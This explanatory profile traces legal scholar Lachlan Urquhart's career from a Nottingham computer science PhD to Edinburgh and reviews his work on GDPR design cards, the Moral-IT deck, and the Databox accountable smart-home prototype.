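# Lachlan Urquhart: from a Nottingham computer science PhD to technology law at Edinburgh

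## Degrees, posts and fellowships

Lachlan Urquhart is a Scottish legal scholar who works across technology law and computer science. He first studied law at the University of Edinburgh, where he is now Senior Lecturer in Technology Law and Human-Computer Interaction, and he has a PhD in computer science from the University of Nottingham. He mainly argues that people who design technology now do some of the work of regulation and need methods for doing it well. He has pursued this argument through design cards that explain data protection law, research on smart devices in the home, and studies of AI used to recognise emotions and faces.

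Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the branch of computing that studies how people use technology and how to design it for them. In a talk at Edinburgh, *User Centric Regulation for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2016), Urquhart said that HCI practitioners build up a picture of the social setting in which people use a technology. He proposed applying the same methods to legal and ethical questions, and thought lawyers had nothing comparable. In an April 2017 interview, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Regulatory challenges of emerging data drive technologies*, he said that the models then current in IT law were abstract and neglected how people use technology in practice. One of his examples was getting informed consent from people who live with devices that collect data in the background. A lawyer can set out what makes consent valid, but it takes somebody who studies use to find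 out whether anyone in the house notices the request and which member of the household answers it.

Much of his work concerns the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects such as meters, speakers and scales that collect data and send it over a network. The main law that applies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and regulators have enforced since May 2018. It places duties on organisations that handle personal data and gives rights to the people the data describes. Article 25 requires a form of privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a system during its design instead of adding it afterwards. A legal duty therefore now applies to decisions that engineers and designers make, most of whom have no legal training.

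### Law degrees and a computer science doctorate

Urquhart took an honours LL.B at Edinburgh and then an LL.M in information technology and telecommunications law, with distinction, at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. For the master's he read a lot of Lawrence Lessig, the American legal scholar known for arguing that software code governs behaviour much as law does. During his doctorate he began to question that idea, or at least to wonder what giving designers hard regulatory problems to solve would mean in practice.

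He joined the 2012 cohort of a doctoral training centre at Nottingham, according to the Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training's *Aligning IT Law and Human Computer Interaction*. Such centres teach each year's students together before they focus on their own research. His first year was close to a master's degree, with modules in science and technology studies, human-computer interaction, human factors engineering, statistics, programming, mobile app building and geospatial information services. His desk was in the Mixed Reality Lab, part of Nottingham's School of Computer Science.

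The lab opened in 1999 with £1.2m of funding. The University of Nottingham describes it as a studio where more than fifty academics, researchers and doctoral students from computer science, psychology, sociology, engineering, architecture and art study how mobile and embedded computing shapes everyday life. From 2000 to 2007 it led Equator, a £10m programme on combining physical and digital interaction, with eight partners. The lab's members then led the creation of the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute and its doctoral centre.

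Horizon Digital Economy Research opened in 2009 as one of several national centres for research on the digital economy. Most of its money came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's public funder for engineering and computing. Horizon's *A Celebration of 15 Years* (2025) lists three grants for the research hub: £12.6m for 2009 to 2015, £4.1m for 2015 to 2020 and £4.1m for 2020 to 2025. The hub involved over fifty researchers and more than 200 outside partners, including companies, regulators and charities. It increasingly studied personal data and whether people could trust the products that used it. More than 190 students have graduated from the doctoral centre, and its last intake should finish in 2029. The institute closed in December 2025. Responsible Digital Futures, a Nottingham group under Bernd Stahl, continues its work, according to Horizon's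 *Our Legacy*.

Urquhart worked among sociologists, programmers, artists and musicians, whereas a doctoral student in a law school ordinarily works alone from statutes, judgments and commentary. Research groups in the lab built prototypes quickly and then studied people using them, with methods ranging from ethnography (close observation of people in their own surroundings) to experiments in simulators. Horizon's farewell brochure calls his time there "formative". His methods support this, though the institute has reason to claim some credit for its graduates. His thesis combines legal analysis with expert interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, workshops and a design tool that he and colleagues built and tested. He also dealt with regulators while still a student. The Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training records two seminars on privacy by design with the Information Commissioner's Office,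 the UK's data protection regulator, in January 2016.

Urquhart submitted his thesis, *Towards user centric regulation*, on 30 September 2016, according to a post of the same title that he wrote that November for the Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training's site. The university's record dates the thesis to 2017, and Horizon gives the same year for the degree. The thesis concerns the role of designers in regulating new technology, with smart meters and the domestic internet of things as its cases. His supervisors were Tom Rodden, a professor of computing at Nottingham, and Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law.

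By the time of that post he had moved from the lab to Horizon itself, as Research Fellow in Information Technology Law. He planned to extend his doctoral work to smart cities and robotics, and to write pamphlets, apps and shared collections of good practice for designers. He meant these especially for small companies, which seldom have their own lawyers.

### Lecturer and senior lecturer at Edinburgh

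Urquhart's profile at the Scottish Institute for Policing Research dates his Horizon fellowship to 2016-2018. He then became Lecturer in Technology Law at Edinburgh, probably in the summer of 2018, since the University of Edinburgh lists him as a visiting researcher at Nottingham, rather than a member of staff, from 31 July that year. No profile gives the date of his promotion to senior lecturer. Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart appointed as a Fellow of the Alan Turing* (August 2021) still lists him as Lecturer. The Information Society Law Centre's *Lachlan D. Urquhart*, a page for a 2022-23 fellowship in Milan, gives the higher title, so he was most likely promoted between the two. Horizon's brochure lists him as an associate professor, which is roughly equivalent to senior lecturer.

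He kept his ties with Nottingham until its Horizon institute closed. Edinburgh Law School's *Dr Lachlan Urquhart part of new £4.1 million EPSRC award* (2020) names him and colleagues at Glasgow, Cambridge, East Anglia, Newcastle and De Montfort as founding academic partners of Horizon's third phase, which ran from 2020 to 2025. This explains why several of his profiles call him a "founding member" of Horizon, although he arrived as a student three years after it opened.

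At Edinburgh he founded and still directs the Regulation and Design Lab, which the law school hosts jointly with the Institute of Design Informatics and the Edinburgh Futures Institute. The Institute of Design Informatics' *Regulation and Design (RAD) Lab* describes a group of doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academics from law, HCI, design, social science and the humanities. Their subjects include the right to repair smart products, surveillance in cities, biometrics and home cybersecurity, and their partners have included the Information Commissioner's Office, the BBC's research department and the consumer organisation Which?. One member, Ewa Luger, also took her doctorate through the Horizon centre, finishing in 2014. She worked with Urquhart on the first data protection cards and is now a professor at Edinburgh.

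He is also a director of CRISP, the Centre for Research into Information, Surveillance and Privacy. He helps manage a doctoral training centre in responsible natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. From 2019 to 2023 he represented the law school in the university's Centre for Data, Culture and Society.

His dates at another Edinburgh centre, the law school's Scottish Research Centre for Intellectual Property and Technology Law (SCRIPT), are less clear. Edinburgh Law School's current profile, *Dr Lachlan D. Urquhart*, lists "Co-Director" of SCRIPT among his present titles but dates his term as IT law director from 2021 to 2025. *Lachlan Urquhart*, a profile from Digital Futures, a host institution in Stockholm, describes him as a former director who served from 2020 to 2025. The starting year could therefore be 2020 or 2021, and either the present title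 is out of date or he has taken up the role again.

### Visiting posts

Urquhart's first visiting post was as a researcher at the Centre for Business Information Ethics, a computer ethics institute at Meiji University in Tokyo, in 2014, during his doctorate. He was a visiting scientist at Fraunhofer AICOS, an applied research institute in Porto, in 2021, and a research fellow of the Information Society Law Centre at the University of Milan in 2022-23.

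He also held a fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The law school's profile lists it as 2020 to 2022, but the school announced in August 2021 that it would start that October. The announcement, made only weeks beforehand, is better evidence of the start date than the later profile, so the fellowship probably lasted about a year rather than two.

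Urquhart's most recent post is a residence in Stockholm, which Edinburgh dates to 2025-26 and attributes jointly to Stockholm University and Digital Futures, a research centre at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The KTH part consists of three week-long visits during 2026. His plans for the visits included presenting his book *Accountable Design*, comparing decks of design cards with Swedish colleagues who work on sustainability, and holding a workshop on AI and robotics in rural Scotland and Sweden.

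### The collaboration with Lilian Edwards

Urquhart has worked with Edwards for longer than he has held any of his posts. She was one of the four founding co-directors of SCRIPT in 2002, according to Edinburgh Law School's *About the SCRIPT Centre*, and by 2015 she was Professor of Internet Law at Strathclyde, where Urquhart had taken his master's. Their first substantial publication together was an article on police use of social media, which he linked to his master's rather than his doctorate.

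In *Privacy in Public Spaces* (2015), Edwards and Urquhart examined the collection of posts, tweets and videos that anyone can see, a practice British police first relied on heavily during the London riots of 2011. Police and intelligence agencies commonly assumed they were free to use this material because it had been made public. UK law had detailed rules on covertly intercepting emails and calls, but very little on collecting public posts. Edwards and Urquhart asked whether, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, a person can reasonably expect privacy in something already published.

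Edwards and Urquhart answered that sometimes a person can, and gave two reasons. Many users of social networks do not think of the place where they are talking as public. Search engines and automated analysis also let the police assemble scattered remarks into something close to a file on a person, the kind of record that had troubled courts in earlier surveillance cases. The second reason is more robust because it does not depend on users being mistaken about their settings, and it becomes stronger as analysis gets cheaper. They concluded that existing law gave inadequate protection. They posted the article in December 2015, and the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published it the following autumn.

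By then Edwards was supervising his thesis with Rodden. Her role mattered because much of the thesis was legal work, though a computer science school was examining it. Urquhart also organised events with Edwards. He helped her run a conference on the regulation of smart cities at Strathclyde in March 2015, and later edited a special issue of the Society for Computers and Law's magazine from its contributions.

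He also wrote chapters for Edwards's books. One, on household computing, was for *Future Law*, which she edited with Burkhard Schafer and Edina Harbinja. Another, on cybersecurity and cybercrime, appeared in her textbook *Law, policy and the internet* (2018). He edited the textbook's second edition with Edwards and Catalina Goanta of Utrecht University, and Hart published it in September 2026. It covers online advertising, predictive policing, platform liability, copyright and data protection, and its themes include privacy by design. Edwards is now an emerita professor at Newcastle University.

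### What "nearly £17m" counts

Edinburgh's profiles describe Urquhart as an investigator on projects totalling nearly £17m. The sum is easy to misread. It adds up the whole budgets of projects on which he was a named investigator, and each budget pays for many people, usually at several universities. A principal investigator leads a project and answers to the funder for it; a co-investigator shares in directing the research. The larger projects, with the roles and budgets that Edinburgh gives, are these:

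| Project | Urquhart's role | Whole budget | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the Future (repair of smart devices) | Principal investigator | £1.2m | 2022–25 |
| Defence Against Dark Artefacts (smart home security) | Co-investigator | £1.2m | 2018–22 |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance Node | Co-investigator | £3.2m | 2020–24 |
| Emotional AI in Smart Cities | Co-investigator | £750,000 | 2020–23 |
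| Doctoral training centre in responsible natural language processing | Co-investigator | £9.75m | 2024–32 |
| Horizon's third phase | Co-investigator on projects within it | £4m | 2020–25 |

Edinburgh does not break down the total, but the first five budgets come to £16.1m, and a few smaller grants would bring that to nearly £17m. Adding the Horizon grant would take the sum past £20m, so the total probably excludes it. If so, the doctoral training centre, which funds many students over eight years, accounts for more than half. His Milan profile, written before that centre existed, gave the figure as "over £6m", and the first four rows add up to £6.35m.

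Urquhart has led only one of the large projects, Fixing the Future, which accounts for about seven per cent of the total. He shared its £1.2m with other researchers. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Completed Research Grants* lists £289,261 for the project, apparently Nottingham's share, and the project's published team list includes six colleagues at Edinburgh, four at Lancaster University and others elsewhere. The Institute of Design Informatics' *Lachlan Urquhart*, an older profile, describes him as having "been awarded" over £6m, which suggests personal grants; "investigator on projects totalling" is more accurate. He has also led several smaller grants, including a one-year project from September 2022 with Andy Crabtree, a long-standing collaborator on smart homes.

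## The doctorate and the data protection cards

Urquhart's thesis at the Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training examines designers' role in regulation and has four parts. The conceptual part combines theories of regulation from law with theories of design from HCI. The legal part maps the rules for smart meters and the domestic internet of things. For the practical part, he interviewed experts about the obstacles to privacy by design, and the design part is a deck of cards.

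Two concepts came out of this work. The first, user centric regulation, is the idea that designers now act as regulators and should start from how people use a technology. Urquhart developed the second, regulatory literacy, from his tests of the cards to describe what that role involves. It seems to mean knowing enough law to recognise a legal question during design and help answer it, though far less than a lawyer knows.

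He worked out much of the theory with Rodden, who supervised him alongside Edwards. Rodden was deputy director of Horizon and, in 2016, also deputy chief executive of the EPSRC, Horizon's main funder.

### Why designers might count as regulators

Lawrence Lessig described four forces that regulate a person: law, social norms, the market and architecture, which includes software. Copy protection on a music file, for example, can stop people copying it whether or not they know anything about copyright. Urquhart and Rodden (2016), in *New Directions in Information Technology Law*, agreed that code can work like this, but objected that Lessig's individual passively receives the pressure of the four forces. The legal scholar Andrew Murray had already given users more agency by treating them as a community that decides whether a rule succeeds or fails. Urquhart and Rodden thought Murray's users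 were still abstract nodes in a network, and a rule that suits such a node can fail in a household where one person installed a camera that four others have to live with.

Urquhart and Rodden also needed a wide definition of regulation to call designers regulators. The sociologist Philip Selznick had reserved the word for control by a public agency with a mandate from the legislature. They preferred the legal scholar Julia Black's definition, which covers any sustained and focused attempt to change other people's behaviour towards an intended result. This easily includes somebody who designs a thermostat to cut energy use, but it also includes an advertiser. The claim that designers regulate therefore depends a good deal on how broad the definition is.

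The GDPR does not give designers this status. Article 25 places the duty of privacy by design on the data controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A designer on the controller's staff is not usually the controller. But somebody has to turn the controller's duty into default settings, screens and storage, and Urquhart's argument is strongest as a description of that work. In the working paper summarised in Horizon CDT's *A Legal Turn in HCI* (2016), he and Rodden pointed out that designers have to apply the law before a product exists, whereas courts mostly judge it after it has caused trouble.

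### What HCI could lend to lawyers

Urquhart's 2017 article with Rodden offers lawyers three concepts from HCI. One is provenance, the history of an object. They describe a project in which a travelling guitar carries decorative codes that link to photos and videos of the people who have played it. If a former player asks for erasure under the GDPR's right to be forgotten, deletion protects that person but leaves a gap in the guitar's record. Urquhart and Rodden suggested that designers and lawyers consider options between keeping everything and deleting everything, such as expiry dates, but did not say whether the player's privacy or the guitar's record should take priority.

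An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular user. A cup affords lifting to somebody who can grip it, and the handle shows how. For personal data, the equivalent would be a device that lets people control what it collects and makes it obvious that they can.

The third concept, trajectories, comes from the design of theatre and mixed reality games. Designers plan a route through an experience, participants wander off it, and the designers find ways to bring them back. Urquhart and Rodden applied this to consent for a smart thermostat. Normally the buyer accepts a long contract while setting up the device, probably without reading it. They cite an estimate that Americans would need 201 hours a year to read all the privacy policies they are supposed to read. Their alternative has four elements:

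- **Time.** The thermostat could ask again at moments that mean something to the household, such as when an energy bill arrives.
- **Actors.** Designers would have to consider visitors and the other companies that receive the data, as well as the buyer.
- **Space.** Parents and teenagers may disagree about the heating, and about a record of which rooms people occupy.
- **Interface.** A light or a sound could signal a new use of data, and a gesture could signal agreement.

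This approach to consent suits a shared home better than a tick-box, but Urquhart and Rodden did not build or test it. Repeated requests could become as tiresome as the contract. The GDPR also requires a controller to be able to prove consent, and a hand gesture in a crowded kitchen would be poor evidence of who agreed to what.

Legal scholars have since disagreed about how to use the word "affordance". Laurence Diver (2018), in *Law as a User*, criticised Ryan Calo for calling law an affordance because, he argued, this leaves it unclear who is offering what to whom. He also thought that Mireille Hildebrandt had used the concept to diagnose a threat to the rule of law and then dropped it when proposing remedies. Diver does not mention Urquhart or Rodden, although he was at Edinburgh's law school and thanked Edwards for discussing the paper with him. His main criticism would apply little to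 their work, because they used the same relational definition and applied it to physical devices.

Urquhart and Rodden could still have used some of Diver's precision. Diver borrowed a scheme in which an object can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action, depending on the user. A thermostat might allow its owner to delete a record of movements, discourage a teenager from doing so and refuse a guest. Urquhart and Rodden called for more control over data but did not work through a device in that detail.

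### The 2015 card study

The cards were meant to present law to designers in a form they already used. Design teams had long worked with ideation cards, which prompt a group to consider topics it might otherwise miss. *Smart Cities*, an article for the Society for Computers and Law, argues that quoting legislation and doctrine at designers does little to start a useful conversation.

Ewa Luger, then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, led the first study. She had already worked with Rodden on consent. Michael Golembewski, the fourth member of the team, had developed an earlier card-based design tool. Luger, Urquhart and their colleagues presented the results in *Playing the Legal Card* at CHI, a major HCI conference, in Seoul in April 2015, when the GDPR was still a draft.

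They began by surveying seven legal academics about four parts of the draft: notification of data breaches, explicit consent, the right to be forgotten and privacy by design. The academics cared more that breach notices were accurate than that they were fast, and worried that people would tire of warnings. Several thought the legal idea of consent was illusory or too fixed. They disagreed about erasure. One wanted people to be able to pull their data out of a system entirely, while another feared that crude deletion tools would damage public debate. The team wrote these concerns into the cards.

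The deck had 35 cards in four suits: ten systems, ten types of user, ten constraints and five on regulation. The team tried it with 21 designers, who had between one and sixteen years of experience. Only five had a working knowledge of data protection law, and one of those was a privacy specialist. The designers worked in four groups, and each group drew its cards blind.

| Group | Members | System | Users | Constraints | Regulation cards |
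|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most experienced, mainly HCI | Always-on wearable health device | Everyone | High user control | Right to be forgotten; explicit consent |
| 2 | Mixed, including the privacy specialist | Wearable cameras for shopping | People aged 65 and over | Limited connectivity; low cost | Data processing; data collection |
| 3 | Four systems architects and an engineer | Car that takes over from bad drivers | Ex-offenders or people on probation | Low energy; maximum data | Explicit consent; breach notification |
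| 4 | Least experienced, mixed | Health device linked to medical records and a store card | Women of all cultures and faiths | Low cost; minimal distraction | Privacy and processing; breach notification |

The task took 30 minutes. Each group turned over its system card first, its user card after five minutes, its constraints after ten and its regulation cards after fifteen. Luger and colleagues put the regulation cards last to see whether designers raised privacy unprompted. Afterwards each group ranked its cards by importance and discussed the exercise.

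Group 3 shows most clearly what the cards could do. When its members learned that their drivers were ex-offenders, they assumed the drivers would hide what they were doing, care little about others and reoffend. The group decided to store data in the car and upload it only at set points. This gave drivers some privacy, but the group's main concern was the company's legal risk. One member said that knowing an ex-offender's whereabouts would bring "a world of bureaucratic pain" if the police came looking.

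Nobody in the group considered consent until they read the card. They then proposed projecting the information onto the windscreen when the driver sat down, and treating starting the car as agreement. As they discussed the idea, one of them said, "We've just designed the Ubicomp [ubiquitous computing] equivalent of terms and conditions haven't we?" and the others laughed. A driver who is late for work will start the car without reading the windscreen, and somebody on probation may feel even less able to refuse.

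The group had kept the data in the car to avoid liability, and the cards led them to agree that this could also support consent and breach notification. But Luger and colleagues do not report that the group came up with a better consent mechanism. The cards had led five engineers to notice a legal problem within half an hour, but they had not solved it by the end.

### What the designers' reactions showed

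The strongest theme across the workshops was a divide between systems architects and programmers on one side and HCI specialists on the other. The architects tended to see data protection as someone else's job, even though architects often decide where data goes and how long a system keeps it. The HCI specialists wanted to start with the user, and every group except Group 3 asked to turn over the user card early. Group 3 was also the only group that preferred to call in an outside legal expert instead of bringing law and design closer together.

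The divide is not clear-cut. Group 3 had drawn cards that gave it an unsympathetic type of user and an instruction to collect as much data as possible, which may partly explain its attitude. The architect in Group 4 who described regulation as "an afterthought" also warned that husbands in repressive societies could use the group's health device to control their wives.

Designers in every group limited the flow of data in some way, usually by storing it locally, but they rarely connected this with the law. Group 2 suggested cameras that switched on in a shop and off at home. Group 1, which had to design for everyone, proposed a charm bracelet. The wearer would clip on a bead to share one kind of data and remove it to stop, so the bead both controlled sharing and showed consent. Luger and colleagues concluded that data protection might reach more designers through principles they already accept,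 such as giving users control.

All the groups ranked regulation third, after the system and the user. The ranking probably overstates the cards' effect, since the participants had just spent fifteen minutes discussing regulation at the researchers' request. The participants thought designers lacked the skills and confidence to act as regulators. The cards did not contain enough law to answer some of the questions they prompted, and Groups 3 and 4 asked the facilitator for more detail about breach notification.

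The study was small and had no comparison group. Each group turned over the regulation cards last, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison, but a one-page summary of the law might have worked just as well as the cards. Nobody built a product, so nobody could check whether the designs complied. The law also changed after the study. One designer in Group 4 found the draft's 24-hour deadline for reporting a breach "quite scary", but the final GDPR allows 72 hours for telling the regulator.

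Urquhart later worked with Rodden, Luger and others on a larger deck covering the whole GDPR, and ran workshops with programmers, interface designers and business strategists. He told Horizon Digital Economy Research that a follow-up focus group turned into a legal clinic, with participants asking about their own situations. The participants thought the cards could help small firms work out which questions to ask, and this is probably the most realistic aim for regulatory literacy. According to the University of Nottingham's *information privacy by design cards*, the team presented the deck to the Information Commissioner's Office in 2016. A related American project, with $175,000 from the National Science Foundation, finished that autumn.

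### The objection about democratic legitimacy

A householder who dislikes a thermostat's defaults can't vote out its designer and has no obvious place to appeal. In the 2017 paper *Ethical Dimensions of User Centric Regulation*, Urquhart accepted that designers do not meet the state's standards of accountability or transparency, but argued that their closeness to users is one route to legitimacy. HCI designers study users and sometimes design alongside them, so they can respond to circumstances that a legislator would never see.

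This is a good reason to think that designers could regulate well, but a weaker reason to think that they have the right to. Designers can understand people's needs without being answerable to them, and most answer to an employer, whose income may depend on collecting data. Users also disagree with each other. Parents may want a camera by the front door while the teenagers it records may not, and a designer's closeness to both does not settle whose wishes should prevail.

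The card study also shows how easily designers can misjudge the people they design for. No older people were present, and Group 2 assumed that everyone over 65 was frail and easily confused. Urquhart could fairly answer that this is why designers should work with real users. But on that view the legitimacy comes from users' participation, and it depends on designers letting users change the product.

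Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where workers, backed by labour law, helped shape the computer systems entering their workplaces. People who buy a smart speaker have nothing comparable. Daithí Mac Síthigh, who reviewed Urquhart and Rodden's working paper for Jotwell in July 2016, thought this part of the argument might be "a turn too far for some", given the continuing debate over the economics of online platforms. He found the paper fascinating overall but noted that some ideas were still developing and that much of its contribution came from setting legal and HCI scholarship side by side. His reservations are more informative than his praise because Jotwell exists for scholars to recommend work they like.

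Mac Síthigh also thought that the growing legal mandate for privacy by design made the paper useful in the short term. That mandate is probably a firmer basis for legitimacy than closeness to users, because legislators set the aim and regulators and courts can check the result. But it leaves designers to choose only the means, so they are not fully regulators.

One of the seven legal academics had raised a different worry in the 2015 survey, that privacy by design could "turn substantial debates about ethics and law into mere software design issues". Group 3's exercise illustrates the danger. Its members discussed where to store an ex-offender's data and how to ask for consent, but whether anybody should monitor ex-offenders' driving was not part of the task, because the cards had already given them the system and its users. Another system card described a government scheme to track truants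 by location, and a team can handle such a brief carefully without asking whether to refuse it.

### The Moral-IT and Legal-IT decks

Urquhart's next decks, made with Peter Craigon at Nottingham, went beyond data protection. *The Moral-IT Deck*, a page from Cardographer, a project that tracks how people use physical cards, traces the decks back to the privacy cards. *Towards Moral-IT and Legal-IT by Design* (2018), from the Horizon institute, announced workshops with Horizon's research teams that March.

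The Legal-IT deck is closer to the first cards than the Moral-IT deck is. Horizon's *Moral IT and Legal IT Decks* lists the five European frameworks that the Legal-IT deck covers: the GDPR, the draft e-Privacy Regulation, the 2016 directive on network security, the 2001 Cybercrime Convention and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. Including a draft was risky in a printed deck, as the first cards had shown.

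The Moral-IT deck has 52 cards, most with open questions, in suits for privacy, security, law and ethics. The question on one of the aces is what is most embarrassing about the team's technology. Other cards cover proportionality and the precautionary principle, giving teams more room to question a project's purpose than the 2015 deck did. In *The Moral-IT Deck*, Urquhart and Craigon (2021) combined the cards with a board for assessing risks. A team names its technology and its main ethical risk, picks about five related cards and ranks them. It then chooses safeguards and writes down what might prevent it from putting them in place.

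They tested the deck and board in five workshops with 20 people, each lasting about two and a half hours. Four groups were academics working on real research projects, an improvement on the invented systems of 2015. The fifth was four people who worked in finance, software and human resources. Participants sorted the cards individually, compared them in pairs and grouped related ones. Urquhart and Craigon concluded that the cards made the discussion more equal, because everybody held some and had to explain them to the others.

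One group was developing a camera system that picked out certain points of interest without storing pictures. To reassure users, the group considered showing the data as a liquid that filled and emptied a container. They then asked whether this would explain the system or mislead people, since data does not behave like a liquid. They reached no answer, but the question was directly relevant to their design.

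The evidence for the deck is otherwise much like that for the first one. There was again no comparison group, and the people who made the cards ran and analysed the study. They gave participants questionnaires before and after the workshops but based the published findings on the discussions, so the paper does not measure how much participants' understanding changed. It also does not follow the projects to see whether the safeguards were kept, and it does not evaluate the Legal-IT deck.

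The industry group is a small check on the 2015 findings. One member said that discussions of ethics at work usually started with the law and then moved to company policy, so regulation was far from an afterthought in that account. The GDPR had come into force between the two studies, which may be part of the reason. But a group of four is too small to establish a trend, and its members still described law chiefly as a limit on what a company may do. They also feared that a less scrupulous competitor could undercut a firm that spent money on ethical design. Cards can help a team notice that problem, but solving it requires enforcement against the competitor.

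Other researchers can download both decks free for non-commercial use, and some have adapted them. *ELSI NOTE 37*, a report held by Osaka University, describes a Japanese version of the Moral-IT deck with simpler wording and new artwork for people without specialist knowledge. Craigon later used the deck to study automated data sharing in the food system, combining it with design fiction, a method in which researchers invent a future technology so they can examine it.

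## Accountable devices in the home

Most of Urquhart's research on household technology began at Nottingham, where he had two main collaborators. Andy Crabtree, of the School of Computer Science, studies how people use technology in everyday life and co-wrote a textbook on ethnography for designers. He and Urquhart worked on making connected devices accountable to the people who live with them, and later on the EU's AI Act. Derek McAuley, who was Professor of Digital Economy and director of Horizon, worked with Urquhart on moving data between services and on smart-home security, and later joined the repair project that Urquhart led from Edinburgh.

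### Why household devices weaken consent

Many household devices have no screen. They communicate through a light, a sound or a vibration, or send their owner to a phone app with a long contract. Under the GDPR, consent has to be informed, specific, unambiguous and freely given, and silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. In *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018) argued that devices that collect data in the background can make these conditions very hard to meet.

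Hidden data flows make the GDPR's other rights hard to use. People can ask a company for a copy of their data, correct it, object to its use, restrict that use, take the data elsewhere or demand its deletion, but they first have to know which company holds it. Cloud storage makes this harder because device makers often keep readings on servers outside the EU, and owners may not know where the data is or whose law applies.

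Devices also share data with each other, often without anybody watching. Urquhart and colleagues gave the example of smart bathroom scales that detect rapid weight loss, a possible sign of illness. A health insurer might require a customer to wear a fitness tracker. If the scales passed their readings to the tracker, the insurer could learn about the illness without the customer choosing to tell it. Urquhart and colleagues thought the scales should share this information only if the customer wanted them to.

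### Complying and being able to show it

Urquhart and colleagues divided the accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR into two duties. A controller must comply with the data protection principles, for example by collecting no more data than it needs, and must be able to demonstrate that it complies. A company that made bathroom scales could handle its data properly and still fail in the second duty if it could not show that it had done so.

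The article does not specify who should receive the demonstration or what form it should take. Urquhart and colleagues drew on the political scientist Charles Raab, who described three levels of accountability. At the lowest level, an organisation reports what it did. At the next, people can question the report, and at the highest, a poor account leads to sanctions.

They also read Article 5(2) together with Article 24 and concluded that controllers must be able to demonstrate compliance with the whole GDPR. This reading is persuasive, since Article 24 refers to processing "in accordance with this Regulation". But it gives a small device maker a lot to prove, so they grouped the GDPR's duties into seven requirements.

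### How the Databox works

The Databox is a prototype mini-computer for the home, which researchers in Nottingham, Cambridge and London developed. Most smart devices send their readings to a company's servers for analysis. With the Databox, the company instead supplies an app that analyses the readings in the home and sends back only the result. Urquhart and colleagues described the process from the writing of an app to its use:

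1. A developer builds the app from ready-made blocks. The development software rates its legal, technical and social risks, such as sending data abroad or controlling the heating.
2. An app store displays this rating next to users' own ratings. Apps that keep all data on the box can earn accreditation.
3. Before installing the app, the householder completes a "manifest". This contains a short description, a fuller notice with the information the GDPR requires, and the legal terms. The householder chooses which devices the app can read, how often it reads them and how often it reports.
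4. The Databox converts those choices into rules. A component called the arbiter enforces them by controlling the app's access to data.
5. The app analyses the data on the box, in a compartment separate from other apps. The householder can preview a result before it leaves, stop the app or withdraw permission.
6. The box logs what the app does, and a dashboard lets the householder check it.

Urquhart and colleagues matched these features to their seven requirements and acknowledged several limits:

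| Requirement | What the Databox does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Limit data collection | Keeps raw data at home and lets the householder choose sources and frequency | Makers still design devices to collect a lot of data |
| Limit transfers abroad | Stores data at home and gives apps that export it a worse risk rating | Results can still travel abroad |
| Respect control rights | Lets the householder preview results, stop processing and revoke access | Once results leave, the householder depends on the company that receives them |
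| Be transparent | Provides layered notices, a live dashboard and a view of how an app reached its result | Software cannot force a developer to write plainly |
| Have a lawful basis | Runs apps only with consent, which the householder can withdraw | A device that first sends data to its maker's cloud stays subject to the maker's terms |
| Keep data secure | Encrypts data in many separate stores and logs access | Finding a breach in the logs may take an expert |
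| Take responsibility | Warns developers about risks and shows the rating to the public | The ratings can be wrong |

Urquhart and colleagues illustrated the process with a home insurance app. The app uses electricity readings to estimate when somebody is at home, combines the estimate with location data and data from alarms and door sensors, and sends the insurer a score. The householder can open a screen that shows each step of the calculation.

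An app for the health insurer would work in much the same way. Its manifest would have to list the bathroom scales as a source, and the customer could leave them out. If the customer agreed, the insurer would receive a health score but no daily weights. This is an improvement on scales that pass on their readings without the customer noticing, but a sudden fall in the score could still reveal the illness. The insurer might also charge more to anyone who refused. The Databox can record that a customer agreed, but it can't show that the choice was free, and it offers no legal basis other than consent.

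The 2018 paper reports no trial with users, and it describes the risk ratings and the view inside an app as early steps. Research on similar tools suggests that some householders would find the controls difficult. In *On the Principle of Accountability*, Urquhart and Chen (2020) review work on Aretha, a home privacy device whose users struggled to judge which internet connections were safe to block. Having the device visible in the living room did get households talking about privacy. The review also covers a study by Timo Jakobi and colleagues in which people wanted detailed information when their smart home was new, but after some years wanted it mainly when something went wrong, so many people would probably look at a Databox dashboard less over time.

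### Reviewing the whole chain

A dashboard at home can't show what a company does with a result after receiving it. Chris Norval, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, computer scientists and a legal scholar at Cambridge, started from this wider problem in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021). They pointed out that one automated decision may depend on sensors, cloud services and machine learning models from several companies. A faulty sensor can cause problems far down the chain, and nobody may be able to see where they began.

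Norval and colleagues proposed "reviewability", which means keeping technical and organisational records so that others can examine a system as a whole. Each company would record which systems it connects to, what data it chose to process, how it assessed the risks, and how it designed and tested any models. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who need them, such as users, auditors, regulators or courts. They argued that this often helps more than publishing a system's code.

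In the insurance example, the Databox could stop the scales' readings from leaving the house, or log that a score had left. If the customer later lost cover, reviewability would help them find out which company's model had misread the score. The Databox protects better against unwanted sharing because it acts before the data leaves, but it covers only one home and not the companies that make the decisions. Reviewability does cover those companies, but it depends on them keeping full and honest records, which they have little reason to do unless a regulator is likely to ask for them.

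### Moving data between services

Before the accountability paper, Urquhart studied another way of giving people control, the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR. This right lets people obtain their data in a machine-readable form and move it to another company. It applies only where a company relies on consent or a contract to process the data.

In *Realising the right to data portability for the domestic Internet of things* (2017), Urquhart, Sailaja and McAuley found that this right is narrower than it first appears. It covers data that people supply and data that a device observes, but not what a company infers from that data. The owner of a learning thermostat could probably obtain a record of the movements it detected, but not the heating schedule it worked out. An owner who changed brands might therefore have to train the new thermostat from the beginning.

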